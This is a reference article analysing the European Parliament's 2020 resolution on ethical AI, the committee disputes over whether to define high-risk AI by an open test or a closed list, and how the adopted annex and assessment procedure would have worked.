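# Ibán García del Blanco's 2020 resolution and its rules for high-risk AI

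## What the Parliament asked for in 2020, and why

On 20 October 2020 the European Parliament asked the European Commission, the EU's executive, to propose a law on artificial intelligence. It used a legislative-initiative resolution, the formal way for its members to request a law, and attached a complete draft of the regulation it wanted on ethical principles for AI, robotics and related technologies. Ibán García del Blanco, a Spanish Socialist member, had prepared the draft. Such resolutions are not binding, and the requested regulation never became law. The EU's general AI law, the AI Act of 2024, grew out of a separate Commission proposal from April 2021.

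The resolution covers subjects from gender equality to the environment, but its most consequential choice was to reserve the heavy duties for high-risk AI. The European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on a framework of ethical aspects* (2020), the version that the committee sent to the full house, contains a short article of principles for all AI: respect for EU law, human dignity, autonomy, safety and fundamental rights. The long list of obligations is in a separate chapter, whose first article limits the chapter to technologies "considered high-risk". Developers of other technologies would have faced some general standards on governance and data handling, and otherwise existing law.

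Members wanted binding rules but restricted the duties to high-risk AI. They thought ethical guidance was a good starting point but could not ensure that the companies that build and run these systems act fairly. They also doubted whether existing law on data protection, discrimination, consumer rights and product safety was still adequate for AI. They kept the rules narrow because they worried about hampering innovation and placing unnecessary burdens on small firms, and they wrote that the new framework should only close gaps in existing law.

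Classification matters a great deal in this design because high-risk systems bear all the duties in the chapter, while systems just below the threshold bear almost none. The draft classed a system as high-risk if it posed a significant risk of injury or harm in breach of fundamental rights and safety rules, judged by the technology's use, its sector and the severity of the harm. Members disagreed over whether that judgement should follow an open test or a closed list.

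### The power to request a law

The Parliament could not introduce this draft as a bill. The Commission has a near monopoly on proposing EU laws, according to European Sources Online's *Parliament's right of legislative initiative* (2020), which summarises a parliamentary research briefing. Under Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, one of the EU's two founding treaties, the Parliament may ask the Commission for "any appropriate proposal" where it considers that a Union act is needed to implement the treaties (European Union, consolidated text, 2016). If the Commission makes no proposal, it must give its reasons.

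The article requires a majority of all the Parliament's members to approve such a request, so absences and abstentions in effect count as votes against. The Parliament had 705 seats in October 2020, so the threshold was 353.

The Maastricht Treaty created Parliament's limited right to request legislation from the Commission in the 1990s, according to a European Parliament fact sheet (2026). Parliament can initiate rules directly on only a few matters, most of which concern Parliament itself, such as its composition and its committees of inquiry. For everything else, it depends on the Commission's response. *The European Parliament as legislator* explains that the Commission has to reply within three months, then either propose legislation within a year or include the proposal in the following year's work programme. If the Commission refuses, it has to give detailed reasons, including an analysis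 of alternatives. The same study describes the timing and substance of the Commission's replies as poor.

In *Political Guidelines*, the programme on which she stood for Commission president in 2019, Ursula von der Leyen backed a right of initiative for the Parliament and committed herself to answering majority requests under Article 225 "with a legislative act". The Irish Times' *Von der Leyen acknowledges bitterness over spitzenkandidat demise* called this perhaps her most radical initiative. But she promised only an act of some kind, subject to the principles of proportionality, subsidiarity (the EU acts only where member states cannot do the job well enough themselves) and better law-making. This left the Commission plenty of room to depart from the Parliament's text.

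The Parliament hardly needed that promise to get a bill on AI, because the same guidelines announced legislation on "the human and ethical implications of Artificial Intelligence" within her first 100 days. By the autumn of 2020, people in Brussels knew that a Commission proposal was coming, probably early the next year. The Parliament would also have a say on that proposal later, since it adopts most EU laws jointly with the Council, where the governments of the member states sit. So the resolution is best read as an attempt to influence the bill while the Commission was still drafting it. That also explains why it included a full legal text, since officials could borrow finished articles more easily than general statements.

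Members were not satisfied with the arrangement. According to Agence Europe's *Paulo Rangel calls for a direct right of initiative for European Parliament*, Rangel, the rapporteur for a later report on the right of initiative, credited the von der Leyen Commission with almost always responding to these requests in good time. He still wanted the Parliament to have a direct right of initiative, and in June 2022 the Parliament called for a treaty change to grant it.

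### The White Paper and its two-part test

The idea of reserving the duties for high-risk AI appeared earlier in the European Commission's White Paper on artificial intelligence, published on 19 February 2020. Von der Leyen had promised legislation within her first 100 days in office. The White Paper came out after about eighty days, but it only set out policy options for consultation. The Parliament's resolution describes the law it requests as a follow-up to the White Paper.

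In the White Paper, the European Commission counted both material harm, such as death, injury or damage to property, and immaterial harm, such as loss of privacy or discrimination in access to employment, among the risks of AI. It argued that the opacity of many AI systems makes it hard to check whether a decision complied with existing law. It concluded that new legislation might be necessary, but that the rules should not be so prescriptive that they burden smaller firms disproportionately. It therefore proposed a "risk-based approach", with mandatory requirements only for high-risk applications. All other applications would stay under existing EU rules.

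That approach needs a way to tell high-risk applications from the rest, and the Commission wanted one that all parties could understand and apply. It proposed two criteria, both of which an application must meet to be considered high-risk.

An application meets the first criterion if it operates in a sector where significant risks can be expected, given what people typically do there. The Commission wanted the future law to list these sectors exhaustively and to provide for periodic review of the list. Its examples were healthcare, transport, energy and parts of the public sector. For the public sector, a footnote listed asylum, migration, border controls, the judiciary, social security and employment services.

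Under the second criterion, an application in a listed sector must also be used in a way that makes significant risks likely. The Commission's example is a hospital's appointment-scheduling system. Healthcare may well be a listed sector, but a flaw in the scheduling software will not normally endanger anyone enough to justify legislation, so the system would not count as high-risk. The Commission suggested judging a use by its impact on the people or companies affected, including whether it produces legal or similarly significant effects on their rights, whether it carries a risk of injury, death or significant damage, and whether they can reasonably avoid its effects.

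Under this test, a company could look up its sector in a list but would have to assess its use by reasoning about the consequences. The draft that the Parliament adopted in October gave companies more certainty because its annex listed uses as well as sectors.

Because the test had two necessary conditions, it would miss any dangerous use in an unlisted sector. The Commission therefore allowed for "exceptional instances" in which a purpose would count as high-risk whatever the sector. One of its two examples was the use of AI in recruitment and in situations affecting workers' rights, which it justified by the importance of such decisions to individuals and by the EU's existing law on equality at work. A biased recruitment program harms the applicants it rejects, whatever sector the employer is in. The Commission added that it might consider further applications affecting consumer rights.

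The Commission's other example was remote biometric identification, together with "other intrusive surveillance technologies". It defined remote biometric identification as continuously establishing the identities of multiple people at a distance in a public space, by checking faces, fingerprints or similar traits against a database. It distinguished this from biometric authentication, which only confirms that a person is who they claim to be.

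An application was high-risk if it belonged to a listed sector and its use was risky, or if its purpose was one of the exceptions. High-risk applications would have to meet requirements on training data, record-keeping, information for users, robustness and accuracy, and human oversight, with special rules for some, such as biometric identification.

The scheme had only two levels, high-risk and everything else. In the same paper, the Commission mentioned that Germany's Data Ethics Commission had recommended five levels, from no regulation to a complete ban. Having two levels makes the law simpler to state, but it also makes the placement of the single boundary between them more important.

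### García del Blanco's aims

García del Blanco belonged to the Socialists and Democrats, the Parliament's main centre-left group. As rapporteur of the Committee on Legal Affairs, he drafted the committee's report and negotiated its compromises. His explanatory statement, printed with the report, is the best guide to what he wanted. It opens with a remark by Deckard, the bounty hunter in the film *Blade Runner*, that replicants are like any other machine, either a benefit or a hazard, and that the beneficial ones are not his problem. García del Blanco replied that public authorities cannot afford this "professional cynicism" and have to look after the benefits as well as the hazards.

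He used this to argue against leaving the industry to regulate itself. Companies pursue profit, he argued, while public institutions have further aims, such as preventing discrimination and making society fairer and more environmentally sustainable. He believed that only public involvement could secure those aims. He wanted the rules set at EU level because separate national laws could break up the single market. He also expected them to bring commercial benefits by building trust in European AI abroad.

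For high-risk technologies, García del Blanco emphasized prevention. Agence Europe's *Parliament supports a mandatory liability regime for high risk artificial intelligence systems* described his report as supporting *ex ante* control, meaning checks made before harm occurs. This approach differs from relying on lawsuits afterwards, though the draft also provided for redress.

His statement is less precise about which technologies he had in mind, describing them as those "highly likely to cause negative externalities" (costs that fall on other people) or those requiring "sensitive materials that warrant special protection". The draft's definition is based on use, sector and severity, and doesn't mention sensitive materials. The statement also refers to establishing a European agency, whereas the draft leaves coordination to the Commission or any EU bodies given the task. García del Blanco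 probably based the statement on an earlier version of the draft, before the committee's compromises changed it.

He also promised little bureaucracy. The regulation was to combine "a highly ambitious set of requirements with regulatory simplicity" and to spare companies complicated systems and heavy burdens. This promise was in some tension with the draft's request that an independent public authority in each member state decide which technologies were high-risk and then check that they complied, which would take a lot of administration. Limiting the duties to high-risk AI would keep down the number of companies affected, but not the burden on each of them. The statement does not estimate that burden. The committee left the matter to the Commission and called an impact assessment a prerequisite for any further legislative step.

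### From committee to plenary

The Legal Affairs Committee debated García del Blanco's committee draft on 12 May 2020, less than three months after the White Paper. Seven other committees gave opinions, including those for civil liberties, the internal market, transport and foreign affairs. Parltrack, a website that follows the Parliament's files, counts 1,489 amendments in the dossier.

The committee approved its compromise amendments on 28 September and voted on the whole report on 1 October. According to the European Parliament's press release on the vote, *Making Artificial Intelligence ethical, safe and innovative*, 20 members voted in favour, none against, and 4 abstained. At the same meeting the committee adopted a second legislative initiative, on civil liability, from the German Christian Democrat Axel Voss. It would have made operators of high-risk AI strictly liable for damage,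 so victims would not have had to prove fault. Classifying a system as high-risk was thus meant to affect liability in court as well as regulation.

The full Parliament voted on 20 October. Besides a handful of amendments, members voted separately on parts of the article on social responsibility and gender equality and parts of the definition of "injury or harm". The definition of high risk depends on the definition of harm, so a broader definition of harm means more technologies can qualify as high-risk. The committee's broad version covered physical and mental injury, financial loss, lost jobs or educational opportunities, loss of privacy and undue restriction of free expression.

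The European Parliament's *Framework of ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* (2020), an official summary of the resolution, gives the result as 559 votes to 44, with 88 abstentions. That was more than 200 votes above the threshold needed to pass, and no one or two political groups could have supplied that many. Still, the vote was easy to cast, because it bound no company or government and members had not yet had to bargain with the Council over any duties. The Commission now had three months to reply.

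## An open test or a closed list: the dispute over what counts as high-risk

Under Article 7 of García del Blanco's committee draft of spring 2020, a technology was high-risk if it entailed "a significant risk of breaching the ethical principles" of the regulation. A recital, an introductory paragraph explaining a law's purpose, named these principles, which ranged from safety, transparency and privacy to gender balance and environmental friendliness. The draft contained no list of high-risk technologies. The wording of Article 7 appears in Parltrack's *Activities of Stéphane SÉJOURNÉ related to 2020/2012(INL)*, a record of amendments that includes one deleting the article.

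National supervisory authorities would decide which technologies met the high-risk test. The draft required their risk assessment to be "impartial, regulated and external" and to follow objective criteria harmonised at EU level. Once an authority found a technology high-risk, it would also assess and monitor the technology's compliance.

The high-risk label mattered less in this first version than in the text the Parliament adopted in October. The articles on safety, social responsibility and the environment applied to "any artificial intelligence", so every developer had to meet them, and high-risk status mainly added an inspection by a public authority. Members of the liberal group, Renew Europe, and of the centre-right European People's Party wanted to limit these duties to high-risk technologies. That made the definition more important, because a developer outside it would avoid both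 the duties and the inspection.

An open test has the advantage of covering uses nobody foresaw. For example, one article of the committee draft barred developers from interfering in elections or contributing to disinformation. A video site's recommendation program might well run a significant risk of breaching that article, and an authority could have classed it as high-risk without waiting for the law to be amended. A list of sectors such as health and transport would have missed it. According to SHERPA, an EU-funded research project, it and another project, SIENNA, advised the committee in May 2020 to define high risk with "unknown and unintended consequences" in mind.

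Having an authority decide also avoids relying on companies to classify their own applications. The Scottish Government's *European Commission white paper on artificial intelligence*, a response to the Commission's consultation, warned that a developer might wrongly rate its own application as low-risk, deliberately or not, and that regulators might discover this only after the application had harmed consumers.

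Companies could not look up in advance whether the rules on high-risk technology covered them. They would have had to predict how an authority would judge their products against principles as loose as social responsibility. The committee draft provided for harmonised criteria, but its recitals left a new European Agency for Artificial Intelligence to outline them. The recitals also gave member states some discretion over how their authorities carried out their mandate, so two authorities could have reached different answers about the same product.

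### Renew's closed list

Stéphane Séjourné, a French member who followed the file for Renew, proposed replacing the open test altogether. Parltrack's *134 Amendments of Adrián VÁZQUEZ LÁZARA related to 2020/2012(INL)* lists some of the same amendments, dated 29 May 2020, under another Renew member's name too.

Amendment 488 restricted the whole regulation to high-risk technologies. It defined these much as the White Paper had, as technologies whose sector and use both made significant risks likely. Another amendment defined "significant risk" narrowly, as "directly endangering" safety or fundamental rights. A third listed healthcare, transport, energy and finance as sectors but allowed for others.

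The Renew definition omitted the White Paper's exceptions for recruitment and remote biometric identification. A clothing chain could therefore have used a biased recruitment program without falling under the regulation, unless the Commission added retail to the critical sectors.

Technologies that met both conditions would go into an exhaustive annex. Under Amendment 70, the Commission would write the annex and, if necessary, revise it every six months by delegated act. The Parliament or the Council could block a change within three months, or six if either asked for more time.

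With a list in place, authorities would no longer have to decide what was high-risk. Amendment 80 deleted the paragraph calling for an external assessment of that question, and amendment 540 deleted Article 7. Authorities would still supervise companies by assessing their compliance, a task Renew moved to a new article. Séjourné wanted one EU-wide list to determine who came under supervision, whereas the committee draft would have had each national authority decide case by case.

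There is a good case for a closed list. A developer could check the annex before investing in a product, and the answer would be the same in every member state. Which industries bear heavy duties is also a political choice, and Renew's scheme would have given the Parliament and the Council a veto over it. Séjourné's amendments justified the narrower scope mainly by the need not to hamper innovation.

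A list lags behind new technology. Changes to Renew's annex would have taken effect six months after the Commission adopted them. A dangerous technology that appeared just after one review could have stayed outside the law for about a year, even if the Commission listed it at the next review.

Amendment 488 also referred to listing "types" of technology, a rather blunt way to sort risks. In a report for the Commission, *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) concluded that the risks of AI depend heavily on context and specific use. The same face-matching software can unlock a phone or track a crowd. A useful annex would therefore need to list uses, as the one the Parliament adopted did.

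### The People's Party's version

Andrzej Halicki, a Polish member of the European People's Party, proposed similar limits. In his amendment to recital F, listed in Parltrack's *143 Amendments of Andrzej HALICKI related to 2020/2012(INL)*, he asked for a proportionate framework that avoided "unnecessary burdens, especially for SMEs" (small and medium-sized enterprises) and covered only technologies whose intended use and sector made significant risk likely. Parltrack's *Activities of Axel VOSS related to 2020/2012(INL)* lists the same amendment under Voss, a party colleague who was drafting the civil-liability report.

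They defined a technology as high-risk if its autonomous operation had a significant potential to harm people by accident, "in a manner that is random and impossible to predict in advance". The significance of that potential depended on how severe and how likely the harm was, and on how the technology was used. Halicki's recitals added details such as the number of people affected and whether the effects were reversible.

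The definition fits a delivery robot that swerves into a pedestrian, but it fits discrimination poorly because discrimination is often systematic. If a lending program always turned down applicants from certain districts, the harm would be neither random nor hard to predict, so the lender could have argued that the definition did not apply.

Unlike Renew, Halicki and Voss kept the risk assessment by national authorities, but tied it to a "common and exhaustive list". The authorities would draw up the list jointly with the Commission and other EU bodies, and Halicki and Voss's amendments gave the Parliament no veto over it. Their proposed annex contained only the White Paper's two-part test and a few examples. Renew had left the contents of its list to the Commission, so in May neither group had written the list it wanted. For AI below the high-risk threshold, Halicki and Voss suggested a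 voluntary quality label.

### Voss's list of machines

Voss did write a list for his own report. His draft on civil liability made the "deployer" of a high-risk system, whom he compared to the owner of a car, strictly liable for damage and obliged to take out insurance. Agence Europe's *Idea of a European artificial intelligence agency is controversial in European Parliament* gives the contents of the draft's closed list:

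- autonomous robots
- autonomous devices for cleaning public places
- autonomous cars at levels 4 and 5, which can drive without a human ready to take over
- autonomous traffic management systems
- unmanned aircraft

The Commission could amend the list with the help of a standing committee of experts and stakeholders.

Every item on the list is a machine that moves or a system that directs traffic, because Voss was concerned with damage to life, health, physical integrity and property. A closed list suits that purpose because operators and insurers have to know before an accident whether the operator must buy insurance.

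When the Legal Affairs Committee debated the two drafts on 12 May 2020, many members complained that the drafts defined risky systems differently. A credit-scoring program might breach García del Blanco's principle of non-discrimination but was not on Voss's list. A street-cleaning robot was on the list, although an authority applying García del Blanco's test might have found no significant risk. Companies would have had to classify the same product twice, under two laws that the same committee was writing.

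The committee narrowed this gap in September. According to Agence Europe's *European Parliament Committee on Legal Affairs says high-risk technologies based on artificial*, the compromises on both reports called for an exhaustive list that the Commission would update. But the definitions still differed. The liability resolution of October 2020 kept its reference to random harm from an autonomous system that went beyond what people could reasonably expect, while García del Blanco's text referred to breaches of fundamental rights and safety rules.

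### Degrees of risk, or rights regardless of risk

Alexandra Geese, a German Green who drafted the internal market committee's opinion, objected to a single threshold. Her amendments, in Parltrack's *195 Amendments of Alexandra GEESE related to 2020/2012(INL)*, would have made legal obligations increase gradually with the level of risk. Systems in the lowest category would carry no additional duties, but no system that might harm an individual or affect their access to resources could be placed there. One amendment would have made systems in the highest category illegal.

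Her scheme resembles the five-level scale of Germany's Data Ethics Commission, which Renda and colleagues describe as sector-neutral and based on the degree of potential harm. A graduated scale makes an error at any one boundary less serious, because a system placed one level too low is still subject to some duties. But it also gives regulators and companies several boundaries to argue about.

Digital-rights groups went further and rejected risk as the basis for the law. Access Now, an international campaign group, made the argument most fully in February 2021, when the Commission was still preparing its bill. Access Now's *The EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights, not risks* describes risk assessment as a tool companies use to weigh their own operational risks. Applied to AI, it would have companies weigh those risks against other people's fundamental rights, which Access Now considered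 non-negotiable. Companies would also have an interest in playing down the risks of products they wanted to sell.

Access Now also objected that if regulators wrongly classed a dangerous application as low-risk, it would escape proper oversight. It considered such errors likely because AI systems that seem trivial can do serious damage. Its example was software that guesses a person's gender from their face, which many people regard as harmless but which systematically misgenders trans people. For other uses, such as remote biometric identification, Access Now thought even a high-risk label was too weak. It argued that the law should ban them because no safeguard could make them compatible with human rights.

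Access Now proposed a mandatory human rights impact assessment for every application in every sector, public or private. The developer or the organisation using the system would have to show that the system did not violate human rights. Access Now accepted that some form of risk assessment could follow, to decide what consequences the findings should have.

Access Now and European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, had already applied this reasoning to the Parliament's resolution the day after the vote. EDRi's *Attention EU regulators* (2020) criticised the text for drawing "absolutely no red lines" and for limiting its transparency duties to high-risk systems. The groups also argued that relying on individual complaints puts the burden on the wrong people. Someone who stays away from a protest because of live facial recognition can hardly quantify the freedom they have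 lost.

The complaint about self-interested companies hardly applies to García del Blanco's text, which gave the assessment to public authorities. The complaint about gaps is stronger, because a closed list leaves out whatever its drafters did not foresee, and the Parliament's text put few duties on anything outside it.

Supporters of proportionate rules could answer the point about rights by appealing to existing law. Halicki and Voss wanted the resolution to state that law on data protection, discrimination and product safety would continue to apply to AI. On this view, people keep their rights at every level of risk, and classification only decides where developers must prove compliance in advance. Access Now itself quoted Europe's data protection authorities, who insisted that rights hold regardless of risk but also accepted the risk-based approach as "a scalable and proportionate approach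 to compliance". The disagreement is therefore partly about enforcement. EDRi and Access Now said that authorities were not systematically enforcing the existing rules. If so, those rules give little protection to people affected by an unlisted system.

Fourteen member states, including France and Poland, argued for narrow rules in a position paper led by Denmark. EDRi reported that they feared the Commission's approach would class too many systems as high-risk, and that they wanted an "objective methodology" that made high-risk AI "the exception rather than the rule". They have a point about cost, since requiring an assessment for every application would cover spam filters as well as border controls. But a method that starts with how many systems should qualify is not very objective, and EDRi and Access Now were right to object that the purpose of identifying risks is to protect people.

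The public consultation on the White Paper, which ran until 14 June 2020, showed disagreement over whether to limit new rules to high-risk applications. *Commission*, Wahl's news item in the legal journal eucrim, reported that 42.5% of participants wanted this limit and 30.6% were sceptical of it. Among businesses, 54.6% wanted it, according to Science|Business, a news service on research policy. It also reported that 42% of respondents wanted a new regulatory framework and 33% thought changes to existing law could be enough. Only 3% thought current law sufficient.

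These figures suggest that the idea of new rules was much less controversial than their scope. Respondents chose to take part, so the figures don't measure public opinion. Some 90% of respondents called possible breaches of fundamental rights an important or very important concern, so many of those who wanted narrow rules must have shared the campaigners' worries.

### The agency and the September compromise

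The proposed European agency was the first part of the committee draft to meet opposition. In 2017 the Parliament had asked the Commission to consider one, and García del Blanco wanted it to coordinate the national authorities, outline the criteria for risk assessment and develop a certificate of compliance. In the May debate the People's Party, Renew, the Conservatives and the far-right Identity and Democracy group all questioned the idea. According to Agence Europe, García del Blanco said he would give it up only if it had "no added value", and not for accounting reasons.

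Renew's amendments suggested considering an existing body, such as the EU's cybersecurity agency or its data protection supervisor, instead of a new agency. Halicki's amendment called for strict rules for cooperation between member states rather than "another one agency". The committee dropped the proposed agency. That probably weakened the case for an open test, because the agency was meant to make 27 authorities apply the test the same way.

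By late September the committee had 75 pages of compromises. Renew and the People's Party won an exhaustive list, based on sector and use together, and had the main duties limited to high-risk technologies. García del Blanco kept the external assessment before harm occurs. The assessment was now described as "impartial, objective and external", which matches Halicki's amendment to the recital on risk assessment, so on this point the People's Party was closer to the rapporteur than to Renew.

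The compromise left out Geese's graduated scale but included a version of another of her requests, that developers of high-risk systems may have to give authorities their documentation, including source code. The campaigners got less than she did. Agence Europe reported that in October the full Parliament rejected an amendment from the Left group calling for a moratorium on facial recognition in public spaces.

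Members also bargained over the annex. According to Agence Europe, they added finance and insurance to the high-risk sectors and removed the environment. But waste management and emission control stayed among the high-risk uses. Because the criteria were cumulative, software for those purposes could count as high-risk only in a sector still on the list.

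## How the adopted rules would have worked

Article 4 of the requested regulation defines high risk as a significant risk of injury or harm in breach of fundamental rights and safety rules, judged by use, sector and severity.

Software would have counted as high-risk only if the harm it might cause involved a breach of law. A bank that rejects a loan application may cost the applicant money, but if the bank applied lawful criteria fairly, that loss would not make its software high-risk. Software that rejected people because of their ethnicity would breach their fundamental rights and could qualify.

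The European Parliament's committee report defined "injury or harm" very broadly, including the effects of hate speech, bias and stigmatisation, undue restriction of a person's freedom of choice, and "any infringement of Union law that is detrimental to a person". That last item covers almost any unlawful effect that leaves someone worse off, so the limits on what counted as high-risk came mostly from the word "significant" and the test of severity.

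Recital 11 gives four measures of severity: the extent of the potential injury or harm, the number of people affected, the total value of the damage, and the harm to society as a whole. It sets no thresholds and does not rank the four. If one system overcharged a million people by two euros each and another blinded one patient, an authority could treat both harms as severe, or only one. The recital's examples don't help much, because it treats violations of children's, consumers' or workers' rights as severe when their scale creates a significant risk of breaching fundamental rights, which is close to repeating the definition of high risk.

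### The annex list

The annex list was supposed to make these judgements more predictable. The European Parliament's *Cadrul de aspecte etice asociate cu inteligența artificială, robotica și tehnologiile conexe* (2020), the Romanian version of the adopted text, has the same eight sectors and fourteen entries for uses as the committee's report. The table gives them in alphabetical order:

| Part of the list | Entries |
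|---|---|
| High-risk sectors | Defence and security; education; employment; energy; finance, banking and insurance; healthcare; the public sector (asylum, migration, border controls, the judiciary and social security); transport |
| High-risk uses or purposes | Allocation of public funds; automated driving; autonomous military systems; elections and political campaigns; emissions control; energy production and distribution; grading and assessing students; granting loans; medical treatments and procedures; public-sector decisions that significantly and directly affect the rights and duties of people or organisations; recruitment; "trading, brokering, taxation, etc."; traffic management; waste management |

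The White Paper had treated recruitment as an exception, high-risk in any sector. The annex has much the same effect because it lists employment as a sector and recruitment as a use. It does not list the White Paper's other exception, remote biometric identification.

Some sectors listed in the annex have few matching entries in its list of uses. Recruitment is the only listed use that clearly belongs to employment. The annex has no entry for software that monitors staff or recommends dismissals, although the resolution mentions that AI can track workers' performance and affect their careers. Members added insurance to the list of sectors, but none of the listed uses mentions setting premiums or handling claims.

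### From risk assessment to certificate

Under Article 14, the national supervisory authority would first assess a technology's risk, using the three criteria and the annex list. The Commission or another EU body would coordinate the national authorities' work. Under Recital 13, the authority should consider the developer's or deployer's views, including any self-assessment, but would make the decision itself. If it found a technology high-risk, it would inform any regulator assessing the same technology under sector-specific law, such as the law on medical devices.

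The resolution calls for this assessment to be *ex ante*, but the articles contain no procedure for bringing a product to the authority. They do not oblige developers to register or submit their products, and they set no deadline for a decision. They have no rule for choosing between authorities when a company sells the same product in several countries. A developer in Lisbon with customers in Warsaw could not have told from the text whether it needed one assessment or two.

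If a technology was high-risk, the same authority would then assess under Article 15 whether it complied with the duties in Articles 6 to 12. A positive result would also cover the software, algorithms and data that the technology used or produced, unless the authority decided to assess those separately or the developer, deployer or user asked it to.

The Commission or a designated EU body would have had to prepare binding guidelines on how to assess compliance by the day the regulation entered into force. For risk assessments, the draft provides only for coordination and general guidance. Risk assessments seem to need binding guidelines more, since authorities are more likely to disagree about whether a risk is significant than about whether a system has a fallback plan.

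Article 16 requires the authority to issue a European certificate of ethical compliance after a positive compliance assessment. But no article forbids companies from selling or using a high-risk technology without one. The resolution suggests that the certificate could be a condition of eligibility for public contracts involving high-risk AI, and that schools should aim to use certified systems, but neither suggestion appears in the draft law. The articles also set no expiry date for the certificate and do not provide for its withdrawal.

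The authority would then have monitored the technology. Article 15 sets no interval for checks, and no article requires a new assessment after a software update, so much of the monitoring would probably have depended on complaints. Under Article 18, the authority would have been the first point of contact for suspected breaches and would have had to assess compliance in such cases, to support people's right to contest what had happened and seek redress. The EU's whistleblower directive would have protected employees who reported breaches.

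The draft sets no fines. It requires member states to take "all measures necessary" to implement the duties, so any penalties would presumably have come from national law and could have varied between countries.

The article numbers here follow the adopted text because the committee's report has many wrong cross-references. For example, the report's article on supervisory authorities cites Articles 13 and 14 for the risk and compliance assessments, which the adopted text corrects to Articles 14 and 15.

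### The common list and the power to update

The annex list contains only sectors and uses. Article 14 also requires the Commission to work with the national authorities to draw up a common list of high-risk technologies identified within the EU. For example, the annex list includes "recruitment", and the common list might have included a particular kind of CV-screening software.

The legal effect of the common list is unclear. Suppose the Spanish authority found an exam-grading program high-risk. If the common list were only a register of such findings, the developer's duties would begin with the authority's decision. But recital 47 calls the list "exhaustive", so the developer could argue that it had no duties until the Commission added the program. The articles support the first reading, since Article 14 makes high-risk status depend on the outcome of the risk assessment and does not mention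 the common list as a condition.

The Commission would have updated both lists by delegated act, after consulting experts from each member state. The Parliament and the Council would have had the same veto that Renew had proposed in May. However, the adopted text replaced Renew's six-monthly review with a duty to update the annex "regularly".

Applying this procedure to the EU's common list would let the Parliament or the Council keep a technology off it for political reasons, even after an independent authority had found the technology high-risk.

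The power to adopt these delegated acts would have lasted five years, and the Parliament or the Council could have revoked it earlier. The draft has no renewal clause, so after five years neither list could have been changed unless the legislators passed an amendment. Article 14 of the adopted text mistakenly refers to Article 20 for the conditions on delegated acts, which are in Article 21.

### What high-risk status meant

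The rules would have imposed duties on developers, deployers and users of high-risk technologies. Article 7 requires "full human oversight at any time" and the ability to regain control, including by halting the system. Article 8 requires a high-risk system to be secure, reliable and easy to explain, to make clear to users that they are dealing with AI, and to indicate how likely it is to make errors if it cannot avoid them. If it fails these standards, it must be possible to disable the functions concerned and return to a safe earlier state.

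Article 9 prohibits bias and discrimination on many grounds, including race, gender, education and criminal record. It allows different treatment only if the aim is legitimate and no less harmful alternative exists. Other articles cover social responsibility and environmental impact. Article 13 gives people and companies a right to seek redress for harm caused by high-risk technologies that breach the rules.

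Article 8 makes "the developer, deployer or user" responsible for complying with the safety features and for being able to demonstrate that compliance. The draft defines a user as anyone who uses the technology other than to develop or deploy it, so the private owner of a self-driving car is a user. Recital 17 limits each party's responsibility to the extent of its involvement.

Only the regulation's general principles and governance standards would have applied to all other AI. Its developers, deployers or users could still have asked the national authority to assess it and issue the same certificate, which a company might have wanted in order to reassure customers. The authority could have limited the assessment to the duties that suited the technology.

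The draft therefore had two levels and, unlike the later AI Act, no chapter of banned practices. Article 12 comes closest to a ban. It allows only public authorities to use remote biometric identification in public areas, and only for purposes of substantial public interest. A supermarket using facial recognition could still have argued that the restriction did not apply to it, because Article 6 limits the chapter containing Article 12 to high-risk technologies. Retail is not a listed high-risk sector, and biometric identification is not a listed high-risk use.

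### Three examples

No authority ever applied these rules, so the outcomes below are this reference's own reading of the text.

Suppose a company uses CV-screening software to rank job applicants and rejects the lower half without reading their applications. The annex lists employment as a sector and recruitment as a use, so the tool matches both parts. The definition refers to the sector where a technology is used, and hiring is naturally part of employment, although a clothing chain might argue that its tool belongs to retail because employment is not a sector in the way that transport is. The definition of harm includes loss of employment opportunity, and biased rankings could affect thousands of applicants. The authority would almost certainly have found the tool high-risk.

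A political party might use software to predict which voters are worried about crime and send them different messages from everyone else. This use is on the high-risk list, under electoral processes and political campaigns, but it does not clearly fall within a listed sector. A party is not a public body, and the public-sector entry mentions only asylum, migration, border controls, the judiciary and social security. Article 10 forbids high-risk technologies to interfere in elections, but it cannot help classify the software because it applies only to technologies that are already high-risk.

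A contractor might use AI to separate hazardous waste from household rubbish. Mistakes could expose workers and neighbours to toxic material. Waste management is on the annex's list of uses, but the committee had removed the environment from the list of sectors. If the contractor burned the waste to generate electricity, the plant might belong to the energy sector and match both lists. A landfill site with the same software and the same risk to its neighbours would match only the list of uses.

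Whether the voter-targeting tool and the landfill system could still be high-risk depends on what the Parliament meant by an "exhaustive and cumulative" list.

### How exhaustive was the list?

One entry for uses in the exhaustive list reads "trading, brokering, taxation, etc.", and the "etc." makes it harder for a company to check whether the law covers its product. An authority could have extended the entry to other financial activities. Software that sets insurance premiums is a likely candidate, because insurance is a listed sector and no other entry fits. An insurer could have replied that an exhaustive list cannot include activities it does not name. Both arguments are reasonable, so the courts would have had to decide.

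The annex also does not pair its sectors with its uses. Its eight sectors and fourteen entries for uses make 112 combinations, some of them unlikely, such as emissions control in education. Other unexpected combinations make sense. For example, a hospital that screens CVs would match healthcare and recruitment even if employment were not a listed sector. But without pairs, companies would have had to guess which combinations the drafters intended.

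The most serious gap is that the text does not settle whether matching the annex is enough to make a technology high-risk. An app that helps a teacher mark weekly spelling tests, for example, matches the annex because it is used in education and grades students. If a match is enough, the app has to meet every duty in the chapter, including an assessment of its environmental sustainability. If the authority also has to find a risk of severe harm, those duties probably don't apply, because a wrong mark in a spelling test does little damage.

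The annex's title supports the first answer, since it describes the listed sectors and uses as ones that "entail a risk of breach of fundamental rights and safety rules". On that view, the drafters had already judged the risk and the authority would only look up the product. But the title mentions "a risk", whereas Article 14 requires a significant one and makes severity a separate criterion. The first answer would also leave the authority almost nothing to assess, so the second is more convincing. Under the second answer, a company could have learned from the annex only that its product might be high-risk.

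### The strict and loose readings of "cumulative"

On the strict reading, the high-risk rules would cover a technology only if it matched both a listed sector and a listed use. They would then not cover the voter-targeting tool or the landfill system, however much harm either might do.

The best support for the strict reading is paragraph 14 of the resolution. It lists sector, use and severity as matters to take into account, then adds that sector and use "should be considered cumulatively". If "cumulatively" only meant weighing everything together, the drafters would have had no reason to leave severity out. The strict reading also matches the White Paper's two-part test and Séjourné's amendments listed on Parltrack. Members later used the word in the same sense. Parltrack's *Activities of Eva MAYDELL related to 2021/0106(COD)* contains an amendment to the Commission's AI bill under which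 a system is high-risk if it "meets the following two cumulative criteria", the first of which concerns its sector.

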